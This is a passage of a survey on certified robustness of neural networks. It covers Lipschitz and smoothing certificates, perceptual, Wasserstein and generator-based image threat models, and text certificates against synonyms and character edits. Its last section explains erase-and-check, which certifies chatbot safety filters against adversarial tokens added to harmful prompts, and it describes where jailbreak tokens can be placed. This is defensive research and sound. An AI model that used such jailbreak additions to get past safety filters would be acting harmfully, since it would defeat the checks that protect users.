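The check also has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues consider randomized smoothing and bound propagation too slow to use on every input, and favour Lipschitz certificates because most of the calculation happens once, before deployment. For the CIFAR-10 network, Tobler and colleagues needed 19 hours to bound the Lipschitz constants in exact fractions, and then about 8 milliseconds per prediction. Murray reduced the 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error.

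### Learned perception in a proof about a vehicle

Robust perception has contributed to safety proofs for whole machines. Mangal and colleagues cite work on camera steering by Calinescu and others (2022) and Păsăreanu and others (2023). This work is linked to robustness because robustly trained networks tend to be more accurate where they are locally robust. The figures in the table are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the network was right on 78% of the certified pictures and 40% of the others.

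Suppose 90% of a vehicle's camera frames pass the robustness check, and the network misreads 1% of these and 15% of the rest. A vehicle that acts on every frame acts on a wrong reading in 2.4% of frames. If it ignores frames that fail the check and slows down instead, the rate falls to 0.9%. Engineers can then use these error rates and a mathematical model of the vehicle's movement to prove a limit on the probability of an accident. If leaving the road takes three wrong readings in a row, and errors are independent, the probability that this happens in any three consecutive frames falls from about 14 in a million to 0.7 in a million.

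This is the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues ask for, and it has the same weaknesses. The error rates come from test frames and may be wrong on a different road or in different weather. Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, because the frames look alike. The calculation also does not cover an attacker, who could choose inputs on which the network is both certified and wrong.

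This argument also works without a certificate, because it requires only a score that separates reliable readings from unreliable ones. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is proportional to the margin, so ranking frames by radius is the same as ranking them by margin. The calculation does not use the proof that no small change alters the label. Robustness training may still help if it makes the margin a better guide to accuracy.

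### Making certificates useful

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions. They mainly compare certificates to differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Companies can advertise its guarantees while giving users little real protection. They do not show that certificates have had this effect, and there would be little to measure because few companies have adopted them. They ask researchers to study how people interpret such claims.

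One proposal is to show a model's certificates only to people with trusted access, because attackers can use them. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can calculate the certificates. A system that refuses uncertified inputs also reveals, with every reply, whether the input passed the check.

Certificates should feed into an organisation's other defences, such as automatic screening and human review. Cullen and colleagues suggest passing the radius on to later stages and combining it with evidence of risk from earlier ones. This fits the result of the two theorems, since evidence about who sent an input might help an operator judge whether the assumption about the attacker is reasonable.

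They want researchers to report memory use, computing time and how easily the work can be split across processors, so that users can compare methods. The annual verification contest compares bound propagation methods this way, but does not include smoothing or Lipschitz methods. They also want tests on data that resembles real use, and a way to interpret the size of a radius. A ball of radius 2 might contain every other picture in a data set or none of them, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

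For the code, they recommend following OpenDP, an open project that gives researchers and developers shared differential-privacy tools and checks both the code and the proofs. The faults Tobler and colleagues found in the earlier certifier are a strong reason to check both. Its code had bugs, and its method of estimating Lipschitz constants could give values that were too low even when programmed correctly.

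Finally, they ask for certificates that match what attackers do and cover systems other than classifiers. These certificates could combine several norms or count the edits to a sequence instead of measuring the distance between images.

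## Certifying more realistic changes to images

Matching what attackers do to images means replacing the norm ball with a better set of allowed changes. Mangal and colleagues' method for rotations needs a formula for the change, and nobody has one for fog, a worn stop sign or evening light. Researchers have tried three substitutes: a learned measure of how similar two pictures look, a measure of how much light must move, and how far, to turn one picture into the other, and a generative model that produces the altered pictures. All three come closer to what people mean by a harmless change, but either the certificates become very small or the proof depends on a neural network whose relevant properties nobody has proved.

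### Learned measures of similarity

When a classifier processes a picture, each of its layers produces a grid of numbers, and pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar numbers. A distance called LPIPS uses this. It runs both pictures through a classifier, rescales the numbers so that large layers do not dominate, and joins them into one long list φ(x) for each picture x. The distance is then

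d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, allow an attacker to make any change that keeps this distance below a limit. To check that the distance matches human judgement, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same, collecting about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack. When the network AlexNet supplied φ, an attack's average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even a network with random weights matched people's answers better than the ℓ2 norm. These are averages over whole attacks, so the distance could still be badly wrong for a particular picture that an attacker chooses.

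Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on adversarial examples within the LPIPS limit and tested them on five other attacks: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, local warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, their best network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of test pictures, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes. They think their network did better because equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓ2 distances, so one LPIPS limit covers them all. Their network classified 72.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

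The same network's accuracy fell to 2.4% under Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within the LPIPS limit. Training against the larger set helped against several narrow attacks, but the strongest attack within the set itself still succeeded on most pictures. None of these figures is certified. A certifier would have to bound the classifier's output on every picture whose distance from the original, as computed by another deep network, is below the limit. This set has no simple shape, and even the attacks could only approximate the step that moves a picture back inside it.

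A more basic objection is that an attacker can exploit errors in the distance as well as in the classifier. If the distance is large between two pictures that look identical, the set leaves out attacks that nobody would notice. If it is small between two pictures that look different, the set contains pictures with other true labels, and a certificate would prove that the classifier mislabels them, as it did for Tramèr and colleagues' digits.

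The second problem is worst when one network supplies both the labels and the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried this arrangement, and it gave the 32.5% result. If the network is insensitive to the stroke that distinguishes a three from a five, it gives the two digits the same label and almost no distance between them. The classifier would then pass a robustness test because the distance measure misses the same difference.

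### A perceptual distance with a guarantee

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) demonstrated the first problem on DreamSim, the best perceptual distance at the time. DreamSim compares pictures by combining the outputs of three large vision networks. Each example in its benchmark, NIGHT, has a reference picture, two variations of it, and people's judgements of which variation looks more like the reference. Ghazanfari and colleagues made tiny changes to the reference pictures and measured how often DreamSim still agreed with people. They also proposed a replacement for DreamSim, which is also called LipSim.

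| Agreement with people | No attack | ℓ2 change of 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network f that turns each picture into a list of numbers of length 1 (length here is the ℓ2 norm, not how many numbers there are). The distance between two pictures is

d(x, x′) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩,

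where the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. For lists of length 1, this sum is 1 when they are identical and falls as they point in more different directions. Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, because f is 1-Lipschitz. Since f(x′) has length 1, the distance from x to any fixed picture x′ also changes by at most ‖δ‖.

The same reasoning certifies the choice between the two variations. Call them a and b, and let the margin be the difference between their distances from x. This margin is ⟨f(x), f(a) − f(b)⟩, apart from its sign, so a change of δ can reduce it by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. The choice therefore stays the same within

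radius = margin / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖.

If the margin is 0.1 and f(a) and f(b) are 0.4 apart, the radius is 0.25. The usual Lipschitz formula, which would treat the two distances as arbitrary scores, would give only 0.05. Like other Lipschitz certificates, this one needs no sampling. Ghazanfari and colleagues contrast it with earlier certificates for perceptual distances, which used randomized smoothing and were loose and slow.

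They first trained f to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet pictures, then adjusted it on the human judgements in NIGHT. The version in the table agreed with people and had a certificate on 62.9% of the tests at a radius of 36/255, on 35.4% at twice that radius and on 11.2% at three times. A version trained for larger margins reached 66.4%, 44.9% and 23.5% at the same radii, and agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered pictures. A rule that always chose the first variation would score about 50% at every radius if the order is random, because no attacker could change its answer, so only the results at the smallest radius clearly beat it.

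The attacks in the table did far less damage than the certificates allow. The version in the table has certificates at a radius of 0.42 for 11.2% of the test images, but it still agrees with people on 82.9% of the test images after an attack of size 0.5.

LipSim's guarantee prevents the failure that Ghazanfari and colleagues found in DreamSim, where a tiny change could give two identical-looking pictures a large distance. For two vectors of length 1, the distance d is half the squared ℓ2 distance between them, so under LipSim's guarantee, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 to a picture gives a d of at most 0.125 from the original.

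LipSim's guarantee does not prevent it from rating very different images as similar. A network that turned every image into the same list of numbers would be 1-Lipschitz, and its distance between any two images would be zero. LipSim avoids this only because it learned from DreamSim and human judgements, and the evidence that it learned well is a test score of about 85%. The proof also covers only changes inside an ℓ2 ball, which a perceptual distance was meant to replace.

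A designer could also build a classifier on top of f, using a 1-Lipschitz final stage. Its scores would then differ by at most √(2d) between two pictures at LipSim distance d. A margin of 0.34, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.24, would also certify every picture within a LipSim distance of 0.029, however much its pixels differ from the original. But the network that defines the distance would again be part of the classifier. The proof would show that pictures with similar lists get the same label, which is nearly true by construction, but it would give no evidence that those pictures look alike.

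### The cost of moving light

The Wasserstein distance avoids learned components altogether. It treats a picture's brightness as a quantity of material, scales it to add up to 1, and measures the least work needed to turn one picture into another:

cost = amount of brightness moved × number of pixels it moves.

In a drawing of 100 white pixels on a black background, each white pixel holds 0.01 of the total brightness. Moving one white pixel into the black place beside it gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The ℓ2 distance is √2, or about 1.41, because one pixel value changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. This is ten times the usual certified radius of 36/255. If the white pixel moves 20 places instead, the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.2 while the ℓ2 distance stays at 1.41. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that the Wasserstein distance also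 grew roughly in proportion to the size of common real-world changes, while the ℓ2 distance did not.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) used this distance as a threat model. With a limit of 0.1, enough to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76%, with 80.7% accuracy on unmodified images. The accuracy of a network with certificates against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, although it wasn't trained against this attack. This supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that norm-ball robustness can carry over to other changes, but the certified network was much less accurate on unmodified images than the ordinary classifier.

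These results may overstate robustness. Finding the best attack inside a Wasserstein ball takes a lot of computation, so Wong and colleagues approximated it and moved brightness only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximation used much less than the permitted distance and made the attack substantially weaker.

Wong and colleagues also explained why standard certifiers fail on this set. In the drawing of 100 white pixels, an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can turn any white pixel black by moving its brightness to a neighboring pixel, but can do this to only about ten at once. Interval bound propagation treats the pixels as independent, so it sets the lower bound of every white pixel to zero. The set that enters the network then includes a completely black picture, so the certifier can't prove anything useful.

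### Smoothing the flow of light

Levine and Feizi (*Wasserstein Smoothing*, 2019) got round this with randomized smoothing. They describe a change to an image by the amount of brightness that flows between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an attacker changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker has moved 0.1 of brightness across two places, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the changed image is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In terms of flows, 0.1 passes from the first pixel to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third, which also adds up to 0.2.

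Levine and Feizi show that this always works, provided that the flows are the smallest that produce the change and distance is counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The Wasserstein distance then equals the sum of the absolute flows, which is the ℓ1 norm, and smoothing certificates for the ℓ1 norm already existed. They therefore add the random noise to the flows. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, the certified Wasserstein radius for straight-line distances is

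radius = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115.

Adding noise to the flows also damages the picture less than adding it to the pixels. For example, the total brightness of a 10 × 10 patch may show whether part of a digit is there. Independent noise of variance σ² on each pixel adds 100σ² to the variance of this total. The same noise on each flow adds only 40σ², because flows inside the patch move brightness between its pixels without changing the total, and only 40 flows cross its edge. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with noise on the flows and 0.0062 with noise on the pixels.

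A radius of 0.0132 covers moving one white pixel of the drawing by one place, but not two. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, about 450 times smaller than the limit Wong and colleagues used for their attack. That radius covers moving less than a quarter of an average pixel's brightness by one place. Sliding the whole picture sideways by one pixel, Gilmer and colleagues' example of a harmless change, has a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 4,500 times the CIFAR-10 radius. A Wasserstein ball is a more sensible set of changes than a norm ball, but the radii Levine and Feizi could certify are too small to include the changes that make it more sensible.

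To fool their MNIST classifier, the known attack needed a median distance about a hundred times the certified radius, so either the certificates are very loose or the attack is weak. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the same kind of smoothing to time series and also found that it had limited success.

The Wasserstein distance only covers changes that move brightness around an image, and in Wong and colleagues' attack only within each colour, so it does not naturally describe a shadow or a coloured sticker. People chose this distance because it seemed reasonable, and the proof does not show that it matches human judgement. But anyone can see from its definition which changes it allows, which is not true of a distance inside a neural network.

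### Letting a generator define the changes

A generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use one to define the allowed changes. They start with pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and an altered version, such as the same photograph with and without fog. A network learns to compress the difference into a code z, and a generator g learns to rebuild the altered picture from the original x and the code. The allowed changes are then

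S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The norm ball here contains codes z instead of images, and a small change in z can alter thousands of pixels together, as fog does. Certification works as it did for rotations, except that the code replaces the angle and the generator becomes the first step of the network. Randomized smoothing with noise added to z gives a certified radius for codes. Wong and Kolter trained certifiable networks this way for image corruptions and changes in lighting.

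They also tested adversarial training on 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog, blur and pixelation. Half of the codes for real corrupted pictures had a length of at most 3.9. When an attacker could choose any code up to that length, the adversarially trained network was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% for a network trained directly on the corrupted pictures. Both figures come from attacks, not certificates. The adversarially trained network's plain accuracy was 94.6%, less than a point below that of an ordinary network, so this robustness reduced accuracy much less than norm-ball robustness usually does.

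Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a learned set lacks the mathematical rigour of a norm ball. They propose testing it by taking a real altered picture that was not used to train the generator, finding the code that reproduces it most closely, and measuring the error. For the corruptions, the average error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, the closest generated picture typically differs from the real one by about 0.07 per value, or 18 grey levels. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is an ℓ2 distance of almost 4, or 28 times the usual certified radius.

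The proof therefore does not cover the real foggy photograph, which is outside the certified set. One way to cover it would be to also certify a norm ball around every generated picture, large enough to contain the real one. Norm-ball certificates could support proofs about realistic changes in this way, but the generator would first have to become much more accurate, or the certified radii much larger.

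### Proofs along a path between two pictures

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) certify a smaller set without sampling. They use an autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns a picture into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image and draw a straight line between the two codes. Decoding the points along this line gives pictures of a head that gradually turns from one side to the other. They then check whether a second network that detects attributes such as "bald" or "young" gives the same answer at every point.

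Methods that enclose the possible pictures in a convex shape cannot answer this. A convex shape that contains two pictures also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, in this case a blurred double face, and the detector may give any output on that image. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the line through the decoder and the detector. Each ReLU bends the line where its input crosses zero, so the line becomes a chain of straight pieces. The pieces multiply and the exact calculation soon runs out of memory, so the program replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and applies interval arithmetic to them. The result is still sound and only slightly less precise.

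For one face, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. When they moved the code in the direction that adds a moustache, 30 stayed the same. The method can also bound the share of a path on which an answer holds. The answer for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the moustache path, and these limits are proven rather than estimated from samples. The two networks together had nearly 100,000 neurons, which is large for this kind of verification.

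Mirman and colleagues state that their proof verifies the detector if we trust the generator, or the generator if we trust the detector. If we trust neither, it proves only that the two are consistent with each other. For example, a generator that could not draw bald heads from the side would make it easier to prove that the "bald" detector handles them. A proof about a line also leaves out every picture slightly to one side of it, including the real photographs of the person turning their head.

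*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to many kinds of change by varying the code from which a generator produces an image. The method requires the image to change continuously as the code does, which ordinary generators do not guarantee. The certificate does not cover changes that the generator has not learned. The paper argues that users will not mistake the certificate for protection against those changes, but Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to make this kind of mistake.

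Better generators do not remove the assumption. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) examines straight lines between the codes of StyleGAN2, a well-known picture generator, and finds warped shapes, deformed textures and pictures that do not clearly belong to either class midway along them. Such a picture may have no correct label, so a proof that the label stays constant along the line is not obviously desirable. The paper found smoother and more natural paths by measuring distance with the internal activations of a robustly trained classifier, so the improved paths depend on another learned network.

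Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, would make the allowed pictures more realistic. They would also make the proof take more computation, because a certifier has to account for every step. If smoothing uses 100,000 samples, as in Cohen and colleagues' main experiments, and the diffusion model takes 50 steps, certifying one picture takes five million runs of the generator's network. The certificate would still cover only the pictures that the diffusion model produces.

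### Why realistic sets depend on learned networks

These methods all face the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified, that a perfect measure of similarity is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A hand-written set such as the Wasserstein ball therefore matches human judgement only roughly. A learned set can match it more closely, but it can make mistakes like any network, and the evidence for it comes from tests rather than proofs. The correlation with human answers, the NIGHT score and the generator's average error all describe typical pictures, so they may miss the exceptions that an attacker looks for.

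Gaps in a generator matter less when nobody is choosing the changes, as with fog and evening light. For a camera on a vehicle, a certificate over realistic weather may therefore be more useful than one over a norm ball, provided that engineers check the generator against photographs from the roads where the vehicle will drive. They can also look at the images the generator produces, including those that come closest to changing the classifier's answer, and reject the set if it contains any that make no sense.

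The learned set provides much weaker assurance against an attacker who can submit any picture, because the attacker can choose one that the generator could not have made. An attacker can also go outside a norm ball, but the ball at least has an exact boundary that an operator can describe. Checking whether a picture belongs to the learned set means searching through the generator's codes, and a failed search does not prove that the picture is outside.

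## Certificates for text and language models

Text has no natural norm ball because it changes in whole words or characters, whereas an image can change by a tenth of a grey level. Certificates are still possible because robustness, as Brau and colleagues define it, needs only a measure of distance between inputs, which does not have to be a norm. Researchers have certified text classifiers against synonyms and typing errors, and chatbot prompt filters against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request.

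### Replacing words with synonyms

Language networks start by converting each word into a list of numbers called a word vector, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. A researcher could draw a norm ball around each vector and certify the network as if the text were an image. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost no point in such a ball is the vector of a word. If the network gives a different label at one of the other points, a verifier has to withhold the certificate, even though nobody could type that input.

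*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines the allowed changes to a text as substitutions of real words. Each word can be replaced with one of up to eight similar words, excluding any that a language model rates as making the sentence too unlikely. The attacker may replace every word that has a substitute. In IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the median review had 10³¹ possible versions and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹, too many to test one by one.

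Jia and colleagues instead use the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and its substitutes. If "good" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), "nice" has (0.7, 0.5) and "great" has (1.0, 0.4), the box runs from 0.7 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Interval bound propagation then passes the boxes through the network, as it does for images.

This required new rules for operations that simple image classifiers do not use. Attention, for example, converts each word's score into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and every other score is at its lower limit. If there are two words and both scores are between 0 and 1, each weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. These limits are correct, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so the next layer's limits also cover the impossible case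 where both weights are 0.73.

The networks were small. The simplest averaged the word vectors of a review and passed the result to a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. Others first ran a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words, or an LSTM, which processes the words in order. Jia and colleagues also tested two models on SNLI, a task in which a network decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, and allowed the attacker to change only the second.

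| Task and model | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, certified training | Certified accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word average | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, word average | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

After certified training, certified accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points below accuracy under attack, so the bounds were close to tight. The training also lowered accuracy without an attack, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB. Adding random versions of each review to the training data helped much less, giving the convolutional network 35% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas attacking the same reviews took over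 three hours.

### Limiting the number of changes

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed only a few replacements in each text, up to a limit δ. Boxes do not suit this rule because they include texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues start with all the versions that differ from the original text x by one replacement, and move each of them δ times as far from x. If v₁ to v_δ are the changes that δ separate replacements make to the word vectors, then

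x + v₁ + … + v_δ = the average of the points x + δ·v₁, …, x + δ·v_δ.

An average of points lies in the smallest convex shape that contains them. The network is therefore safe against δ replacements if it is safe everywhere in this shape, called a simplex.

With so few changes, Huang and colleagues could often measure a network's exact robust accuracy by running it on every possible version of a sentence. They did this for single sentences from film reviews, allowing up to three typing errors in which a neighbouring key replaces the right one. An adversarially trained network got 74.9% right under the attack it had trained against, but only 25.8% when they tried every version. A network with certified training got 73.1% on both tests. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network. For synonyms, the gap between the two training methods was small,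 with 76.5% for certified training and 74.6% for adversarial training.

The typing-error result is strong evidence for certificates because it repeats what happened with image defences, in an experiment where the right answer is known. It also shows that text sometimes allows a much simpler proof, which is to run the network on every version of a sentence. With three synonym replacements, the film-review sentences had at most 5,136 versions each, few enough to run through a network of any size. With three typing errors, the maximum rises to 1,436,026. Interval bounds need two forward passes however many versions there are.

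### Deeper networks

Interval bounds work only for shallow networks. Huang and colleagues used networks with a few layers and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds gave no usable result on BERT, an influential language model from 2018, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. If each of twelve layers tripled the width of the intervals, the final intervals would be more than 500,000 times as wide as the initial ones.

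Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. An earlier method, SAFER, makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each with synonyms, and takes a vote among the network's predictions. According to the 2022 paper, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as it gained robustness, because its random replacements connect many words with unrelated meanings. Jia and colleagues had met a similar difficulty when they considered giving each group of linked synonyms a single vector, which would make any network robust to those synonyms. Chains of similar words put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

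The 2022 paper's own method, also a form of smoothing, certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp business reviews. These are useful figures for a classifier, but BERT is tiny compared with current chatbots, and both tasks only involve classifying reviews as positive or negative.

### What synonyms leave out

A certificate for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that it does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion. People reword sentences in many ways that keep few of the original words in place, and replacing one word at a time cannot produce most of them.

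The allowed changes can also include ones that alter a text's meaning. Word vectors record which words appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors. If the substitution rules allow one to replace the other, a certificate proves that the network gives the same label to opposite opinions. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits. Jia and colleagues reduced the risk by using vectors in which antonyms are far apart. Earlier work had found that people usually gave texts the same label after changes made under similar rules.

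Negation is a harder problem for any certificate of this kind, because it should change the answer. Jia and colleagues certified a word-average network on 68.9% of reviews. The network averages word vectors regardless of their order, so it must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label. Its certificates are valid, but they do not show that it handles negation correctly.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, reports experimental evidence for this criticism. In tests by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, models trained with interval bounds to resist word substitution were not robust to changes in syntax and meaning. The survey gives negation and sarcasm as examples of what a better definition of robustness should cover.

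La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose such a definition, which they call semantic robustness. A linguistic rule, such as "negate the opinion", turns one sentence into a set of new ones, each with its own correct label. Let p be the model's performance on the task, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect, and let p′ be its average performance on the new sentences. The model is robust to the rule at that sentence if

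p′ ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. The new sentences can therefore have a different correct answer from the original, which a norm ball or a list of synonyms does not allow.

Semantic robustness, however, concerns an average rather than the worst case, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on the particular sentence an attacker chooses. Somebody also has to write the rules for generating new sentences and check that the results make sense, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used templates for this. If a template produces a finite list, a program can test every sentence on it, but the list covers only the ways of negating that its writer thought of. Semantic robustness is a better test of language skills, but it does not lead to a proof about every rewording.

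Certificates can still help people examine a model's reasons. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that finds the smallest set of words that guarantees a prediction, however the other words change within the allowed limits. For the tweet "Is delighted by the beautiful weather", the word "delighted" alone was enough. Readers can judge whether the words it finds are good reasons for the prediction, which relates to Mangal and colleagues' idea of conceptual soundness. The method would expose a classifier that relied on an actor's name, even if swapping in synonyms never changed its answer.

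### Counting edits to characters

Another way to measure a change to a text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. For example, "cat" and "carts" are two edits apart. The set of texts within a few edits of the original includes real typing errors and deliberate misspellings, and defining it requires no list of synonyms.

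*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) applies the Lipschitz certificate to Levenshtein distance. If one edit can reduce the gap between the two highest scores by at most 1, and a text has a gap of 2.4, then two edits cannot change its label. Certifying this takes a single forward pass. The method, LipsLev, is an alternative to RS-Del, a form of randomized smoothing that classifies many copies of the text with characters deleted at random and takes a vote. The table shows results on AG News, a dataset of short news items sorted into four topics.

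| Method | Plain accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev (most accurate version) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.0097 seconds |
| RS-Del | 48.2% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.68 seconds |

LipsLev is about 170 times faster here and certifies far more. But the four AG News topics are equally common, so a program that always answered "sports" would have a certified accuracy of 25% at every radius. LipsLev's certified accuracy is above 25% at one edit but below it at two. On another set of texts, one version of LipsLev certified 14.7% at one edit and RS-Del certified 22.0%, so neither method is always better.

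Huang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 87.1% on AG News with up to two typing errors, but their attacker was much weaker. They allowed only one wrong key for each character, which gave at most 722 versions of a text with one error. A text of only 200 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, has up to 5,200 replacements, 200 deletions and 5,427 insertions, or about 10,800 versions one edit away. Insertions and deletions also shift every character after them. A certifier therefore has to cover a large range of inputs even for two edits, which are a small change to a reader.

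### Adding text to a harmful prompt

Synonym and edit certificates assume that the attacker wants the altered text to look like the original, but a jailbreak may add a long string of obvious nonsense. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for this case with a method called erase-and-check.

The method needs a safety filter, a program that reads a prompt and labels it harmful or safe. Chatbots read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erase-and-check removes up to d tokens from the prompt in every way the threat model allows, runs the filter on each shortened version and on the full prompt, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. If an attacker has added no more than d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter therefore sees the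 request without the additions, and

share of altered requests caught ≥ share of original requests caught.

Measuring the right-hand side does not require running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on plain harmful requests, and the result is a lower bound for every addition of up to d tokens. Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 of them to the end of a prompt, and the proof covers them all without testing any.

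The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Take a request of 16 tokens, about the average in their harmful prompts, to which an attacker adds four. The full prompt has 20 tokens. If the additions can only be at the end, the method checks the prompt as it is and with one, two, three and four tokens removed, which makes 5 checks. If they may form one block anywhere, there are 20 single tokens to remove, 19 pairs, 18 triples and 17 blocks of four, and the full prompt makes 75. If they may be scattered, the method has to try every choice of up to four tokens out of 20:

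1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks for 4 added tokens | Checks for 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 5 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 75 | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6,196 | about 55 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to label requests, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT that they trained on safe and harmful prompts, caught all 120 harmful requests in its test. These detection rates are the certified figures for all three rows of the table, at any d. Catching all 120 requests is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The requests were also blunt and only 8 to 33 tokens long, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

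A filter that called everything harmful would get 100% certified accuracy, so the result matters only if safe prompts still pass. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one shortened version in a thousand, and errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 531 checks would reject 41%. In practice, DistilBERT did much better because its training included shortened safe prompts. It accepted 98.3% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens erased anywhere. Llama 2 accepted 97% when the erased tokens came from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when they could come from anywhere.

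The checks also take time. With DistilBERT on one A100 GPU, checking a prompt took at most 0.3 seconds when the adversarial tokens formed a block. When they were scattered, it took 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens erased, 4.59 with four and 28.11 with six. Certificates against more than a few scattered tokens are therefore impractical, though Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that used scattered tokens.

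They also tested quicker versions that skip most of the checks. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of the attacked requests in 0.03 seconds, but it offers no guarantee. The attack targeted the filter alone rather than the quicker method built around it, so the 90% is weaker evidence than the certified 92%.

### Why a majority vote certifies less

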